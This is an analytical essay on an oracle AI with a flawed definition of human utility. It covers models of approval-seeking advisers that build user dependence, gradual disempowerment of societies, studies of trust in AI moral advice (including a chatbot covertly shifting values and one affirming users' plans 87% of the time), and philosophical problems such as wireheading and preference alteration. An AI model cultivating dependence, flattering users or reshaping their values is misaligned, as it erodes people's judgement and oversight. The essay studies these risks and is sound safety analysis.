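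Resets also face a practical difficulty because reliance is a habit of the person. Oberman describes a reset as wiping memory, but deleting an oracle's records of past conversations does not make its users forget that it was right for years. The model can represent this by having reliance return to a high level after each session. The reset would then still remove any incentive to build more reliance, but the existing reliance would remain.

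### An honest adviser with a wrong definition

The results about building dependence don't apply to prase's oracle, because it gains nothing from approval. Setting *α* to zero in Oberman's model raises the patience threshold to 1, so the adviser never builds dependence. The result about guaranteed value still applies, because it holds whatever the adviser's motives are.

An adviser that does seek approval might look just as honest as one that doesn't. With the numbers in the main example, its best strategy is to answer helpfully whenever people already follow more than 47% of its advice. Jones and colleagues found that people mostly followed an AI adviser from the first conversation, so a real adviser might start above that level and never need to flatter anyone. The absence of flattery would then be poor evidence that its influence is small.

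People would come to rely on an honest oracle only because it was useful. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this process. A person does some tasks alone and delegates the rest to an AI. They delegate more when the AI performs better than they do alone, and less when it performs worse. Their skill improves with practice and fades as they delegate.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that, apart from exact borderline cases, such a person ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. Small differences at the start can decide which. With the paper's default settings, if the person and the AI both begin with a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a person who starts by delegating more than a third of their tasks eventually delegates all of them. If both begin at 0.9, that threshold drops to about 5%. As the AI approaches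 perfection, almost every starting point leads to complete delegation.

Huang and Vishnoi's model is closer to prase's story than Oberman's account is, because nobody in it has a bad incentive. People delegate because the AI does better work, and their results improve at first. Huang and Vishnoi also find that people who overestimate the AI's skill are more likely to end up fully dependent. But their model is theoretical, and they did not fit it to data on real behaviour. It also assumes that someone grades every piece of work and that a person practising alone eventually becomes perfect. Before people carry out a plan to maximise human utility, nobody can grade it that way.

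Oberman's model leaves out this loss of skill. It compares the person's position with how well they could originally do alone. If that ability declines, the person loses more than the model counts, and a reset would not bring it back.

Sharma and colleagues argue, though, that losing a skill need not disempower people. They give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A lost skill disempowers people, on their account, when they need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. In prase's story, the skill people most need to keep is telling whether a plan is good, and they get little practice at it when an adviser makes their plans for them.

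Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. A driver who hears an unexpected instruction to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. These people can guarantee at least as much as Oberman calculates, so their loss may be smaller than his formulas suggest. It is an open question whether relying more on advice always lowers what they can guarantee.

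This omission makes the model too pessimistic about prase's story in one important respect. Only the oracle's ranking of outcomes is wrong, so people could accept its forecasts and choose among the plans by their own values. In the earlier example of a government with three plans, an official who read the forecast for the top-ranked plan could see that it would turn out badly. This works only if people still read the forecasts and the forecasts mention what the definition ignores.

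Finally, in the model, what people want stays fixed. Years of advice might change that too, perhaps by teaching people to value whatever the adviser counts as utility. The error in the definition would then shrink because people's values had moved towards the definition, and they might sincerely approve of a result they would once have rejected. Oberman's measure would still show a loss, because it is based on the person's original values.

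### From one adviser to a whole society

Oberman's equations describe one person with one adviser, whereas prase's story requires a large part of humanity to act on the same plan. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When they only learned from one another's experience with the AI, their levels of trust became more alike, but the group relied on it no more than before. In a version where seeing others skip checks made skipping more attractive, a measure of overreliance (unchecked use, weighted by how wrong the answers were) rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making checks visible instead reversed the trend.

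The simulation shows that imitation is enough to spread unchecked use, but it doesn't measure how strongly real people imitate each other, because Biswas set that strength in advance. If the effect also occurs among real people, reliance can grow without any of the messages in Oberman's second equation, because people see their colleagues following the oracle.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument for whole societies. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded mainly by oil depends less on taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on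 a much larger scale if it replaces most human work and thought.

They argue that competition would push everyone in this direction, since firms and states that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to those that did not. Attempts to fix one system could also weaken another. For example, a government that taxed AI companies and distributed the money would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed anything from them. Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if no AI plotted against anyone and each pursued the goal its owners gave it.

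Oberman presents the advice model as a precise version of this argument's core loop. The model shows how people can lose control through small steps that each look harmless. But Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about AI taking over the work that makes people necessary, and Oberman's model does not represent wages, taxes or armies. An oracle that only answers questions does none of that work. A government following the oracle's plan would still depend on officials and soldiers, who could refuse to carry it out.

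In this respect prase's story is less dangerous than gradual disempowerment, because society still needs people's cooperation. But people's deliberate control over society's direction weakens. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. If voters and the opposition ask the same oracle, elections no longer provide an independent judgement of its plan.

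Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People form movements, fight over new technologies and change their minds about them, any of which could slow or reverse the process. The criticism is a little harsh, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They support this with historical parallels such as the tobacco industry's lobbying, but don't work out how organised opposition would fare. Oberman's model has a similar gap, because people's reliance on the adviser can fade but they never turn against it.

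Political resistance could also keep a cap from lasting. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and countries that accept one may fall behind those that don't. Oberman adds that the people who run an institutional cap are also users of the system. If these officials ask the oracle how much influence it should have, they let its advice set the cap, but the bound on people's losses assumes that the adviser's advice can't set it.

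## Does trust earned on factual questions carry over to advice about goals?

In the earlier example of a government with three plans, the oracle predicted every result correctly but ranked the plans by a bad standard. An oracle's record on factual questions is evidence only about its predictions. People who follow its advice on goals because of that record are also trusting its standard, which the factual questions did not test.

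Most of the trust an oracle earns through its forecasts should therefore not extend to its advice about goals. People may not make this distinction. They tend to say they are wary of moral advice from machines, but in one large experiment participants followed it about as readily as advice from a person.

### What 3,000 right answers show

Suppose people have checked 3,000 of an oracle's answers and found no errors. If the answers are independent, an oracle with a true error rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 3,000 right, and one with a higher error rate would have a smaller chance. Statisticians would therefore give 0.1% as the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For any long run of *n* right answers, the bound is about 3/*n*.

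The bound holds only for questions of the same kind as the ones people checked. A thousand correct forecasts of tomorrow's weather do not test a forecast of the climate in fifty years. The answers are also not independent if they all rely on one model that happens to suit present conditions. A plan to maximise human utility would change more of the world than any earlier question covered, so the oracle's record is weaker evidence even for its forecast of what the plan would do.

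The oracle's record of correct factual answers provides no direct support for the utility definition. Suppose that before the oracle answered any questions, people thought there was a 30% chance of a serious error in the definition. The oracle did not use the definition in any of its 3,000 answers, so a perfect record was equally likely whether the definition was right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a serious error is therefore still 30%, and more answers of the same kind would not change it.

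People might also try to test the oracle on moral questions, but they would need agreed answers to mark it against. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, point out that there is often no consensus on the right moral decision, and that ethical theories recommend incompatible actions in the same case. They asked 1,008 people in the UK about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find a group of people in hiding. Where killing one person was the means of saving the others, 42.3% favoured the killing, 45.7% opposed it and 12% were unsure. If these people marked an adviser's answers, fewer than half would agree with it whatever it recommended.

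Even a long run of advice that people agreed with would be weak evidence that the definition of utility behind it was sound. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommends the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children. Another recommends it because turning down this job leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. They agree now but would probably disagree when the bigger offer came. Similarly, an oracle AI with a flawed definition of utility could give sensible advice on everyday choices for years and still give terrible advice on a much larger one.

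### When the record should count for something

Some trust may reasonably carry over. People who built a very accurate oracle were probably careful, and careful people are more likely to have defined utility correctly. The oracle's factual record is therefore indirect evidence that the definition is right.

Suppose half of all teams that build oracles are careful and half are careless. A careful team has a 90% chance of producing an oracle with a perfect factual record and a 20% chance of getting the utility definition badly wrong. For a careless team, the chances are 30% and 80%. Before anyone sees the oracle's record, the chance of a bad definition is 50%. A perfect record raises the chance that the team was careful from 50% to 75%, which lowers the chance of a bad definition to 35%.

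That is a real but limited improvement. Even if the record proved that the team was careful, the chance of a bad definition would still be 20%, the rate assumed for careful teams. The true rate could be much higher. Builders of a factual oracle can correct it whenever events prove it wrong, whereas a mistake in a definition of utility may never cause a failed forecast. The people who write the definition may also not be the ones who earned the record.

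A factual record can also be evidence of honesty. If an oracle has repeatedly given governments unwelcome forecasts that came true, people have some reason to think that it reports what it computes. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but honesty does not correct a flawed definition. The record is more useful when people ask factual follow-up questions, such as how many families would lose their homes under the oracle's plan, or whether the definition counts that loss. But the answers only help people who think of the right questions.

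The case for extending trust from factual questions to moral ones is strongest when the moral question depends on facts. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI could mislead this person by describing a forest with endangered species as degraded scrubland. It could also describe the forest accurately but press the person to accept that economic needs should come before the environment. An oracle's record on factual questions is a good reason to believe its description of the land. If the person has already decided to oppose any project that destroys an endangered species' habitat, that description settles the matter.

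Trust can therefore carry over almost completely when people supply the aim and ask the oracle how to achieve it. It can also carry over when one option is better by every standard that anyone in the dispute holds. It doesn't carry over in the same way to "How do we maximise human utility?", because the answer depends on the oracle's definition of what counts as better and how much each gain or loss matters.

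An oracle could also answer factual questions about people's values, such as which of two outcomes most people would choose after a week's thought. People could check the answer by asking a sample of the population, and a good record on such questions would be direct evidence that the oracle understands what people prefer. Somebody would still have to decide whose choices count and how to combine them. (Whether a very capable system would supply the right standard without being asked is a separate dispute.)

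### Wariness of artificial moral advisers

In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett tested whether people trust moral advice from machines. In the first study, each of the 1,008 participants judged a dilemma and then read an adviser's recommendation. The researchers presented the adviser as either a human expert with extensive training or an AI, but used the same advice for both. Some advisers recommended sacrificing one person for the greater good, while others rejected the sacrifice because killing is wrong. Each participant then judged a second dilemma with a different adviser of the same type.

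The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping. In one, an engineer had to choose between volunteering to rebuild houses and spending the week with her lonely mother, who was housebound after an operation. The table gives the standardised effect of describing an adviser as human. Positive numbers mean people rated human advisers higher. Myers and Everett treat an effect of about 0.3 as small to medium.

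| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Willingness to trust it on other issues | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Blame for someone who follows its advice | −0.22 | −0.11 |

Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues and put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser in future. Myers and Everett report the opposite pattern for AI advisers, and suggest that people regard good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. If so, even a run of good moral advice might earn an oracle less trust than it would earn a person.

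In the second study, participants also trusted advisers who rejected the greater-good option more than those who recommended it, with an effect of 0.42, partly because most participants rejected that option themselves. But in dilemmas about harming someone, advisers who recommended the harm were still trusted less after Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice.

This is somewhat reassuring about prase's story, since an oracle trying to maximise human utility might well recommend sacrificing some people for others, and people would probably resist a plan that did so openly. After the same adjustment, however, the distrust was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI ones. Participants also expected AI to give greater-good advice, so they may have held it against AI less.

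In the last two studies, with 189 and 377 people, participants rated advisers before learning that any were artificial. The larger study used a scenario in which a gunman would blow up a building unless an employee killed a colleague. Participants most trusted an adviser that always rejected the killing, even over one that changed its answer when the number of lives saved rose from 5 to about 1,000. Myers and Everett conclude that consistency was an important source of trust. Consistency would be a poor reason to trust the oracle, because a machine that applies the same flawed definition to every question is perfectly consistent.

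*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* is good evidence of an initial reluctance, but it doesn't test whether trust carries over. The AI advisers were descriptions on a screen, with no record of answering factual questions. Participants gave ratings and did not have to act on anything. They trusted the AI less than human experts, but their trust in it was still usually above the middle of the scale. An earlier study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), found a similar reluctance. When asked how willing they would be to consider asking an AI for moral advice, people gave an average answer of 2.38, where 3 meant "somewhat".

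### Do people follow the advice anyway?

People may follow moral advice from a source they have a low opinion of. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read a recommendation attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". Half the versions included an argument for the recommendation. The table shows the percentage who then judged it right to push the stranger.

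| Adviser | Argument included | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the identity of the adviser had a statistically significant effect. Among people who followed the advice, those who got it from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than those who got it from the moral advisor. When the advice came with an argument, for example, the ratings were 2.8 for ChatGPT and 3.2 for the moral advisor on a scale from 0 to 6.

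Krügel and colleagues suggest that people followed the advice because it offered an easy way out of a painful choice. If so, prase's story may not depend on trust carrying over from facts to goals. People could ask the oracle a hard moral question simply because it will answer, and accept the answer with relief. But the experiment is limited evidence for this. It took place in May 2023 with ChatGPT's answers from the previous December, and it concerned a single imaginary dilemma. It also had no group without advice, so it doesn't measure how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have said alone.

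When real money was at stake, advice had no detectable effect on how much people chose to donate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (a standardised difference of 0.92). Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

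Maier and colleagues' participants preferred the AI, whereas Myers and Everett's preferred the human, probably because the two studies compared the AI with very different people. Myers and Everett described experts with extensive training. Maier and colleagues used fellow participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525. People may well trust an AI more than a stranger who makes little effort but less than an expert.

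ChatGPT mostly endorsed what people already planned to do, so the donations don't show that people would ignore an oracle's advice. By Maier and colleagues' count, it affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model with no user involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount to users, the average was £36.70. An oracle with a fixed utility definition would not adapt its aims to each user, so users would more often have to choose between its advice and their own plans. The gap between £97 and £36.70 also suggests that testing an adviser's values without users could give a misleading picture of the advice it gives them.

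Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others as further evidence that people act on what chatbots tell them about their lives. According to the study's title, people readily follow personal advice from AI "but it does not improve their well-being".

Conversations with a chatbot may also change the values by which people judge its advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. A chatbot with secret instructions then argued for a more lenient view of acts that a person had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts first rated above 5 had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. For the 26 who also had acts first rated below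 5, the average rating of those acts had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

Some of that change could have happened without the chatbot, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Ratings of the comparison acts stayed about the same, but their average started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Still, the sample was small, and the chatbot was trying to persuade, which prase's oracle never does.

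### Moral verdicts in everyday use

Sharma and colleagues looked for three potential harms in conversations with Claude. The closest to prase's story is "value judgment distortion potential", which occurs when users delegate moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to an AI, so that the AI's values could override theirs. In mild cases, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion about values but remains in charge. In moderate cases, the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong. In severe cases, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

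Severe cases were rare, making up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, which took place over a week in December 2025. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, would still have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases every day.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture or on health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

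Users almost always asked for the moral verdicts. In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, users typically asked "am I wrong" and "what should I do". Claude often responded by labelling someone's partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave, and users seldom objected.

Many of these questions mix facts and values. A person who asks "is this manipulation?" wants to know what their partner is doing and whether it is acceptable. Sharma and colleagues observe that a judgement of someone's character can belong to either category, depending on how close it comes to a question about goodness. People may therefore extend their trust from facts to values because they do not notice that the question has changed.

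Such conversations seem to have become more common. Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms rose over that period, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise could mean that people came to trust Claude with more personal questions as they got used to it, but there are other explanations. Personal subjects became more common in the sample, although the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to mention their troubles. They may also have complained less about ordinary failures as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those that users rated. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus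 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average when the conversation contained signs that a user had actually judged or acted against their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the way these cases were identified partly explains the low ratings. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case where a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted. They warn that this is weak evidence of safety, because people may not notice such a change or may never return to tell the AI about it.

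None of this shows that people trusted Claude's values because they trusted its facts. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether the people asking for moral verdicts had first come to rely on Claude for code or information. The experiments on moral advice could not test this either, because their advisers had no factual record. Jones and colleagues did vary an adviser's record, but they asked only factual questions, and a good record increased reliance only when people learned the right answers.

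A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers would give some participants an adviser that answered dozens of factual questions correctly and others an adviser that was often wrong, and would tell both groups whether each answer was right. Both advisers would then give the same moral advice. If people followed the accurate adviser more often, trust would have carried over.

### Consulting an adviser and acting on its answer

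Asking an oracle about goals does little harm if people treat the answer as one opinion among several. The catastrophe in prase's story happens only if they act on the answer without checking it. Many people seem to treat asking the oracle and acting on its answer as separate decisions.

Park and colleagues asked 121 people in the US and the UK to choose among three AI advisers after reading their advice on eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers had built the advisers from each participant's answers to a values questionnaire. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

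When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases. This suggests that many people consult an adviser to hear a different conclusion from someone who cares about the same things. When Park and colleagues described new tasks in which the AI would have a role, participants shifted towards the adviser that matched them on both counts. They also became more cautious as the AI's control increased, rejecting all the advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one and in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

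In the other 62% of choices, participants were willing to let an adviser act. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures show what people would accept in principle, not what they would do with a real decision. In about 1 in 5,600 real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it. One common reaction was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

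Drafting falls between consulting and acting. In another version of the forest example, a person who wants to protect the forest but is short of time asks an AI to write their comment for a public consultation. The comment may not express their position, even though they understood the facts and never asked the AI what to value. A politician who asks only for help with wording could bring an AI's priorities into public debate in the same way. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to write political speeches.

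Using an AI to write a speech is very different from adopting its plan for a country. The member can change the draft before delivering it, and other members can argue with the speech and vote against what it proposes. A minister who put an oracle's policy through the same process would still be consulting the oracle, and would be acting on an unchecked answer only if the oracle's recommendation replaced that process.

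## What would a definition of human utility have to settle?

A definition of human utility has to settle what makes a life go well, whose lives count, how to compare and add them, and how to treat people who may never exist. It must also settle whether changing what people want is an acceptable way to satisfy them. Philosophers disagree about all of this, and under some plausible answers, the highest-ranked plan is one that hardly anyone would choose. A specification error can therefore come from a good-faith choice between respectable theories, even with no mistake in logic or programming.

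### Happiness and the experience machine

One simple definition of a person's utility is the happiness in their life, counted as pleasure minus pain. It is appealing because happiness seems good for its own sake, whereas money seems to matter mostly for what it brings.

The compulsory happiness in *The Friendly AI Game* follows from this definition. In prase's version, the oracle recommends "wireheading" everybody, which means stimulating their brains to produce constant pleasure, and tells people they have a duty to do this to others even against their will. After the majority defeats the dissidents, humanity turns into "happiness automata" and dies out, still happy.

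The dissidents' objections would carry little weight in the calculation, because it would count only their unhappiness before the procedure and not the refusal itself. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 6 points and a wireheaded day 10. A dissident who spends the month before the procedure in terror, at −10 a day, loses 480 points compared with an ordinary month. The extra 4 points a day after the procedure make up for that in 120 days.

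The extinction at the end happens only if the definition also makes the mistake of ignoring future people. If it added up the happiness of everyone who will ever live, an empty world would add nothing to the total, so the oracle would advise that the automata have successors.

The best-known argument against this definition is a thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). A machine can give people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank and believe it is all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct. He later described a man who feels wonderful and never finds out that his friends only pretend to admire his work and his children secretly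 detest him. Few parents would wish such a life for their children.

Some people say they would plug into the experience machine. Nozick asked them whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they already believed that nothing but experience could matter. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) objects that people might refuse the machine and be wrong about their own good, so the argument works only if people necessarily desire what is best for them. Nozick's later version avoids that premise by claiming that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it. But a hedonist can deny this, so the thought experiment gives a reason to doubt the happiness definition without refuting it.

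Even people who care only about happiness have to decide how to add it up over a life. Nozick pointed out that most of us would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if both contain the same total happiness. If utility is defined as the sum of each day's happiness, the two lives are equally good.

### Satisfied preferences and altered people

The economist John Harsanyi rejected the happiness definition for similar reasons. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* argues that people want real success and real love, and that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, not themselves. Harsanyi proposed that a person's utility is the degree to which their informed preferences are satisfied, meaning the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with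 pneumonia may ask for a useless drug because he believes it is the best one, but his informed preference is for the drug that works. This definition is attractive because it corrects people's mistakes while leaving each person the judge of their own life.

A definition of utility that counts whatever preferences people end up with has the awkward consequence that changing what people want can raise their utility. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has six of them, so her score is 60%. Society could work for years to provide the other four, or it could give her a drug that stops her wanting them. Either way her score rises to 100%, but the drug takes less work. The highest-ranked plan is then to alter people until they want only what they already have. *Dreams of Friendliness* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI kills off humanity and replaces it with a form of life that has no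 objection to being happy all day in a little jar.

Hardship can have a similar effect without any drug. People who have long gone without schooling or political rights may stop wanting them. Philosophers call preferences shaped in this way adaptive preferences. Under a definition that takes them at face value, the lives of people who have learned to expect little would seem to need little improvement. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita rejects the view that individual welfare is all that counts in judging a society, and argues for a standard of comparison that does not depend on each person's own attitudes.

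Harsanyi's theory has a partial defence against altering people, because it evaluates a person's whole future by their present preferences. Most people today would hate the thought of the drug, so the plan would score badly. But once they had taken it, the same rule would use their new preferences and count against restoring the old ones. This defence also doesn't protect people who are not yet born, since they have no present preferences, so an oracle could advise raising the next generation to want very little.

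Forbidding every change in what people want would go too far, because it would rule out education and the treatment of addiction. Harsanyi would settle an addict's case by the addict's own considered judgement. He also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands many times a day. Someone still has to decide which preferences are spurious, and if the oracle decides, it could dismiss people's objections to its plan as spurious.

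*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that a definition based on informed preferences also counts some benefits more than once when people care about each other. If a child gains 10 points and five relatives want that gain purely for the child's sake, the definition counts it for the child and again for the relatives. An equal gain for an orphan adds less to the total, so the oracle would favour people with many well-wishers. The paper concludes that Harsanyi's own reasoning, followed through, leads back to defining utility as happiness.

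### A list of goods

A definition could instead name the things that make a life good, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, and give each a weight. A person's utility is then the weighted total of the good things they have, whether or not they want them. This definition explains what is wrong with the automata, who know and achieve nothing, and with the woman who took the drug, who still lacks four good things.

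The highest-ranked plan under such a list is the one that produces the most of the listed goods. If the list gives a high weight to knowledge and leaves out freedom, that plan might be compulsory study for life. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* warns that strongly optimising for only some human values does not guarantee a good result overall. How much harm a missing value does depends on how hard the oracle pursues the others. Whoever writes such a list also has to defend it to people who would have written a different one. Harsanyi's theory avoids this problem by deferring to each person.

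### Comparing and adding lives

The term "human utility" excludes animals, which is a major decision that should be made deliberately. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* argues that an ethics based on the interests of others naturally leads to a strong case for prioritising animal welfare over human welfare. An oracle would never recommend this if it counted only humans, but it might recommend little else if it counted every animal equally.

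The oracle has to compare gains between the people who count. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which should go to the friend who would enjoy it most. But people's choices do not reveal a common unit for this comparison. If Ann's utility numbers all became ten times larger, she would make the same choices, but her interests would count ten times as much in any total.

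Harsanyi thought people could estimate a common unit of utility by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. He accepted that they would often make mistakes and that some cases might be hopeless. For example, if a group claims to love a kind of abstract art that no one else enjoys, outsiders may never know whether the group enjoys it as much as its members believe.

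If a definition measures utility in the wrong unit, maximising it sends resources to whoever has the largest numbers. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who always gains more happiness from resources than other people lose by giving them up, so maximising total happiness means giving the monster everything. Derek Parfit thought the example too far-fetched to test a moral theory, since nobody can imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours. But an oracle could be misled by large numbers that don't correspond to any such life. *Dreams of Friendliness* mentions an AI that builds lots of tiny agents with happiness counters set to large numbers.

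Once the units agree, there is an influential argument for adding them. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about individuals who choose rationally under risk and a social ranking that meets the same standard of rationality. Suppose the social ranking also favours any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes. Then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ,

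where *U*₁ is the first person's utility and every weight *a* is positive. Before Harsanyi, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the summing part of utilitarianism had no clear foundation. The theorem still leaves the weights open. Treating everyone equally makes them equal, but only after someone has chosen the units.

Other philosophers reject the sum. John Rawls judged a society mainly by its worst-off members. If one policy gives two people 10 points each and another gives them 30 and 4, the second has the higher total, but the first is better by Rawls's rule because its worst-off person gets more.

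### Total and average utility

As Harsanyi noted, maximising the sum of people's utilities is equivalent to maximising their average when the number of people is fixed. An oracle's plan for all of humanity would affect how many people are born, so the two goals can disagree completely. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) compares three possible worlds, in which a wellbeing of 0 marks a life neither worth living nor worth ending.

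| World | People and their wellbeing | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Z is the best of the three by total utility, and A is the best by average utility. The total view seems plausible because a life worth living is good, and more of a good thing is better. But it implies what Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit pictured these lives as free of suffering, with "muzak and potatoes" as their only good things.

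In *The Friendly AI Game*, a population is bred to the edge of starvation to supply the oracle with easy questions. One player asked how many total utilitarians would welcome this outcome anyway. Another replied that an imaginative utilitarian would not, because there would be much better ways to use the same world.

Parfit gave a reason to agree with that reply. A person needs a lot of resources to reach the point where life is worth living, and those resources add nothing to total wellbeing. Suppose a country has 1,000 units of resources, each person needs 10 to reach a wellbeing of 0, and wellbeing beyond that is the square root of the person's remaining units. With 99 people, each life is barely worth living and the total is about 31. The total is highest with 50 people, at about 158, but the average is highest with only one person.

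A total definition favours a larger, worse-off population when each person needs fewer resources. If each person needed only 1 unit to reach 0, the best total would come from 500 people with a wellbeing of 1 each, instead of 50 people with about 3.2. So a total definition might give reasonable advice for years and then recommend something like Z once technology had reduced the resources needed for a bearable life. Parfit argued that a theory which ranks a terrible outcome highest is already flawed, even if nobody can bring that outcome about. For people following an oracle's advice, the flaw becomes harmful when the outcome becomes possible.

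The average view has its own strange results. Parfit observed that it could favour a future in which only the best-off nation, such as the Norwegians, has children. The exact wording also matters. If the definition averages over the people alive at a given time, killing everyone except the happiest raises the score. With two people at 90 and 50, killing the second raises the average from 70 to 90. Parfit's version averages over every life ever lived, so an early death lowers the score by making one of those lives worse.

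Some philosophers try to keep the total view but avoid favouring Z by counting an extra life as an improvement only if it is well above the point where life is worth living. Parfit (2016) describes such a view. One way to apply it is to subtract a fixed threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding. With a threshold of 2, Huemer's world Z still has a higher total than A, at 100 million to 98 million. With a threshold of 2.1, A has the higher total, at 97.9 million to 90 million. Whoever wrote the definition would therefore be deciding between two very different futures by choosing a number that no experiment could measure.

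A high threshold causes a different problem. If the threshold is 5, adding ten people with a wellbeing of 4 counts as a loss of 10, while adding one person with a wellbeing of −1, a life worse than nothing, counts as a loss of only 6. The oracle would therefore rank creating the one miserable person above creating the other ten.

### Asking what people would want on reflection

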